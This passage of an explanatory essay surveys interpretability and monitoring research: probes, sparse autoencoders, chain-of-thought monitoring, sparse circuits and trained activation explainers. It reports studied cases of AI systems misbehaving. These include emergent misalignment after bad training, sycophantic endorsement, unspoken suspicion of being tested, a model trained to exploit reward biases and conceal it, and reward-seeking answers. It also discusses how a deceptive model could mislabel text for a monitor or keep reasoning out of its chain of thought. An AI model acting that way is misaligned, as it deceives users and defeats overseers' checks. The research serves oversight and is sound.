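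The team said it would make autoencoder research a lower priority, citing similar results elsewhere. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found that simple methods matched or beat autoencoders at probing and at related tasks such as spotting faulty data. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders had some use. They had used theirs to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a flaw that the ordinary probe might otherwise have exploited.

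OpenAI's own comparison, a month later, was somewhat more favourable to autoencoders. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested monitors on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, using an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents. The monitors had to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. With enough labelled examples, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on most of these tasks, but on unfamiliar data they did worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests.

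The comparison also included a much simpler monitor, asking GPT-4o whether the text contained, say, violence. This needed no labelled examples and was often hard to beat, although every kind of probe was much better at detecting false answers. The best all-round method was to ask the model the question and run a probe on its activations just before it answers. Adding an autoencoder brought little benefit. Asking alone might do better still in a fairer test, since Tillman and Mossing put little effort into the wording and did not let the model reason before answering.

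They gave one reason not to rely on asking a model whether text is safe. A model that has learned to deceive might recognise the monitoring question and label unsafe text as safe, especially if it shares weights with the model it monitors. A probe reads activations from the original conversation, so there is no monitoring question for the model to recognise.

None of these monitors used explanations of the latents. A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, but it works whether or not anyone knows what a latent means, so the experiments test the latents more than they test automated interpretability. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the test was unfair even to the latents, because the researchers had started from a human concept of harmful intent, and the model might represent that concept slightly differently. The objection has some force, but a monitor has to detect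 what people care about.

In the same discussion, the researcher Sam Marks wrote that many people had valued autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model. He thought the results should change their minds. He had never expected so much himself, and thought vague, approximate interpretability could already be useful. Leike's case for cataloguing every unit was close to enumerative safety, which other companies have also moved away from. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from fully decomposing models towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

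### Tracing misaligned answers

Autoencoders were more useful to OpenAI for investigating a problem it already knew about. Other researchers had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that training on bad advice in several fields had the same effect. A model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

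To find out why, the OpenAI team used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and picked the roughly 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most. They then added each latent's direction to the model's activations, and kept the 10 latents that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting the same directions made misaligned models behave better.

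The researchers explained the latents only after that, partly by hand and partly by having OpenAI's o3 model apply the 2023 method. Automated explanation had become the last step of an investigation, and they applied it to 10 of the 2.1 million latents. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on speech by morally dubious characters. They suggested that GPT-4o had learned such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice brought them out.

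This latent also gave an early warning, with its activation rising when just 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers had chosen the latent because they already knew what behaviour to look for. When they ranked latents without using the test questions, the toxic persona latent was still in the top 100, though they did not know whether they could have identified its role that way. They described the case as relatively easy.

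The finding has held up outside OpenAI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found related features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

In December 2025 OpenAI published a method that needs only the misbehaving model, with no earlier version for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, collected good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each latent had contributed to each answer:

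contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, d is the latent's direction, a is the model's activation, and ā is the average of a over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activation. A latent's contribution is large if moving the activation along d makes the answer more likely and a already lies further along d than usual. The formula is an approximation, but it avoids running the model once for each of about two million latents. The researchers subtracted each latent's contribution to good answers from its contribution to bad ones, then intervened on the 100 latents with the largest differences. More of these latents changed the model's behaviour than of the 100 chosen with the earlier method.

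The researchers applied the method to a model with emergent misalignment and to another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both cases. GPT-5 described the text that most activated this latent as "long-form political argumentation". When the researchers amplified the latent, GPT-5 described the model's output as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary".

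They named it the "provocative" latent, after its effect. The first description may be accurate about what activates the latent, but it doesn't indicate that the latent can make a model misbehave. Someone searching a catalogue of 2023-style labels for signs of misalignment would probably have missed the most important entry.

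## Chain-of-thought monitoring, sparse models and trained explainers (late 2025–2026)

By 2026 OpenAI checked its models mainly by reading what they wrote while they worked, a much simpler method than labelling latents. Its newer models reason in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called this the company's "primary bet" for testing whether its alignment methods work.

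Chain-of-thought monitoring let a weaker model check a stronger one, which researchers had only hoped for in the 2023 neuron study. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for attempts to cheat on coding tasks. A weak monitor probably works better on a chain of thought than on neurons because the reasoning is already in English.

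A model's chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or put errors into it, and the model often gave the same answer. In others, a hint in the prompt changed the answer but never appeared in the reasoning.

Pachocki's argument for monitoring holds even if some chains of thought are unfaithful. OpenAI trains its models by grading the results of their reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so training creates no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. If a model can do a hard task only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor can read how it did the task. Pachocki acknowledges that monitoring won't expose misaligned tendencies that a model can act on without writing anything down.

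In July 2025 he was one of 41 authors, from several AI companies and research groups, who recommended the method but called it fragile. The paper was *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen months later he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages, which blurs the line between what it trains and what it leaves alone.
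- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had taken comfort from their weakness at this, in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.
- Models have become much more capable without any written reasoning.

Newer model designs may make the third problem worse. Gizmodo covered a report that OpenAI had trained its Astra model with recurrent depth, which lets a model run its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety to date. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny it.

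He hopes to improve chain-of-thought monitoring, partly by training monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. OpenAI already uses internals to some extent. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system for internal use starts with activation probes, which don't require explanations, and then brings in models that review and investigate.

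Interpretability is hard to find in OpenAI's wider account of its safety measures. The main headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cover containing models during research, testing their alignment, monitoring them and protecting against misuse. A press summary, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, describes monitors, isolated computing environments and safety reviews, but does not mention interpretability. Monitoring seems to have taken over most of the role the Superalignment plan gave to automated interpretability. OpenAI has also brought in outside expertise, and the four organisations in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include Goodfire, where Cammarata works.

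### Models with few connections

OpenAI's interpretability team warned in November 2025 that relying fully on chains of thought would be "a brittle strategy", and its own work took a very different approach. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Dan Mossing and four colleagues trained small language models, similar in design to GPT-2, while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Each neuron had only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model. This method trains a model to be less tangled from the start, whereas a sparse autoencoder tries to untangle a model that has already been trained.

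The team chose a set of simple tasks and, for each one, cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do it. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code, where text that opens with a single quote must end with one, and likewise for double quotes. The circuit works in four steps:

1. It records single quotes in one channel and double quotes in another. (A channel is one of the numbers that the model carries from layer to layer.)
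2. Two neurons turn these into a signal that there is a quote and a signal for which type it is.
3. At the end of the text, an attention step, which moves information between tokens, finds the opening quote and copies its type forward.
4. The model predicts the matching quote.

This circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections. These results are much stronger evidence than an explanation score. This account also covers what the model does with the result, whereas GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons were limited to when a neuron was active.

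For harder tasks, the team could give only partial explanations. One concerned how a model tracks a variable's type. An attention step copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later step copies the type from there to where the code uses the variable.

At a given size, sparser models had simpler circuits but were less capable. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, which suggests the approach could extend further. But the models were much smaller than leading ones, large parts of them remained unexplained, and sparse models are inefficient to train and run. The team hoped either to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models or to find more efficient ways to train interpretable ones.

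### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao defended this kind of work in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, while other researchers were turning to more practical goals. He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms can settle questions that its behaviour can't, such as whether it is scheming. He compares this to using a debugger to look inside a running program instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also argues that understanding should last longer, because developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when a new kind of model will break it.

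Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal. One of his tests is to run the model on activations simulated from explanations and see whether it performs as well as before. OpenAI's researchers ran a similar test on GPT-2 small in 2024.

He says every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. It also means that no method has yet come close to fully explaining even a small model. His examples of progress are narrow. A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, but did not cover the neurons. The sparse models do tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But neurons picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder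 to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. The commenter argued that answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since a perfect answer would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make it wrong. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if it aims only for more confidence, but still wanted people to pursue it, partly because it may carry over better to very different AI systems.

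This objection seems right about perfect understanding, and Pachocki has similar doubts. He compares studying neural networks to neuroscience, which uncovers small mechanisms without fully describing how the whole behaves. OpenAI's 2023 bet offered a way around the limits of human memory, because AI systems could hold the detail and answer people's questions about it. The commenter's definition of full understanding excludes such delegation, with good reason, because people would have to rely on the AI's answers being faithful.

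### Explainers trained for the job

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method closer to OpenAI's original idea. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to turn an activation into English and another to turn the English back into the activation. Two of the original researchers, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, co-wrote the paper.

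The first model, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the subject model. The researchers take the subject's activation at one layer and one token and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt where a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about it. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the subject's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation.

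These two models do roughly the jobs that GPT-4 did as explainer and simulator. But GPT-4 read text excerpts and described when one neuron was active, whereas the verbalizer sees no text and describes the whole activation at a single moment. OpenAI also used GPT-4 as it was, while Anthropic trained the verbalizer and reconstructor for the task, to minimise this loss:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the real activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

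variance explained = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A method that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If predicting the average gave an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations gave 0.15, the method would explain 70% of the variance.

In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets, imagining what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries, which brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer when the reconstructor recovered the activations accurately, which raised the variance explained to 0.6–0.8.

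The loss doesn't reward explanations for being true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. Leike had warned about this problem with optimising an automatic score. Anthropic's researchers therefore added a penalty for straying too far from the style of the first stage. They also tested whether the explanations contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

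It is unclear whether the method gets better or worse as models grow. Variance explained was lower for Claude Opus 4.6 than for two smaller Claude models, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The researchers trained the three pairs for different lengths of time, so they did not treat this as a controlled comparison.

### What the explanations found

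The explanations helped Anthropic find a fault in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and explanations from well before the answer repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples.

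The method also detected things that the models did not write down, which chain-of-thought monitoring would miss. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On seven of those 10, it never wrote this suspicion down. On one evaluation, a blackmail scenario, the written text revealed more than the explanations did, perhaps because the researchers examined only 50 tokens of each long response.

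In the most demanding trial, an AI agent had to work out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. Agents that could read the verbalizer's explanations identified the cause without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

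This is good evidence that the explanations are useful to an auditor, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on knowledge of the invented study already in its own weights, as well as on the activation. The result also depended on the layer, since verbalizers trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The explanations helped agents find the cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

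The explanations often contain invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations mainly for themes and check important findings by other means.

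The verbalizer takes too much compute for constant monitoring. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Identifying without explaining

In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld argued that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. They imagine an explanation that lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list, so the score might hardly change if the explanation instead added that the model was guessing the reader's social class.

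They are right about the score, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that nothing in the loss ties an explanation to the meaning of an activation. In their tests, deleting a single true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was noisy. The researchers tested only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

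Intervention gives better evidence. While completing a rhyme about a carrot, Opus 4.6 seemed to plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model switched to "mouse" or "house".

In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This result is more convincing than the rhyme, because the edit did not contain the answer. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

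Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output, but say this doesn't prove that the verbalizer describes them correctly. The edit might work like an extra instruction that penalises even numbers, without changing a belief. They make a similar point about suspected tests, where the state might represent that a prompt looks artificial rather than a belief about being tested. For a safety team, whether a state counts as a belief may matter less than whether changing it has the predicted effect. The criticism is more serious for the many claims that nobody has tested in this way, especially claims about hidden goals, because there may be no independent record to check them against.

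Their proposed remedy uses Anthropic's tools. A researcher would edit one claim in an explanation and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score does not support that claim. If it does, the researcher can apply the difference to the subject model and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. But the success rate on the rhyme was about half, so a failed test would not show that the claim was false.

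### Agents that test explanations

Testing claims one at a time is slow, so other researchers have given the job to AI agents. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes several explanations of a feature and tries to find where they fail. For each explanation, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The agent runs the prompts through the subject model, scores the explanation on seven measures and revises it where it did worst. If quite different explanations do equally well, the system reports the feature as polysemantic.

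The 12 similar prompts address the 2023 score's bias towards broad explanations. An ordinary automated method labelled one feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent tested the feature and found that it responded to informal French instead.

A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the last figure comes from only 60 features. These results are less impressive than they seem, because the system made up to four revisions. If the original and its revisions were all equally good, a revision would rank first up to 80% of the time by chance. The revisions were sometimes very similar to each other, which would reduce the effect of chance. The agent also knew which measures it had to improve.

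Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied the system to autoencoder features and to neurons in models whose weights are mostly zero, the type that Gao's team had trained. The system works on one feature at a time, whereas OpenAI had hoped in 2023 for one that worked on whole circuits. It can intervene on a feature to test whether the model's output changes, but by default the result does not affect which explanation ranks first.
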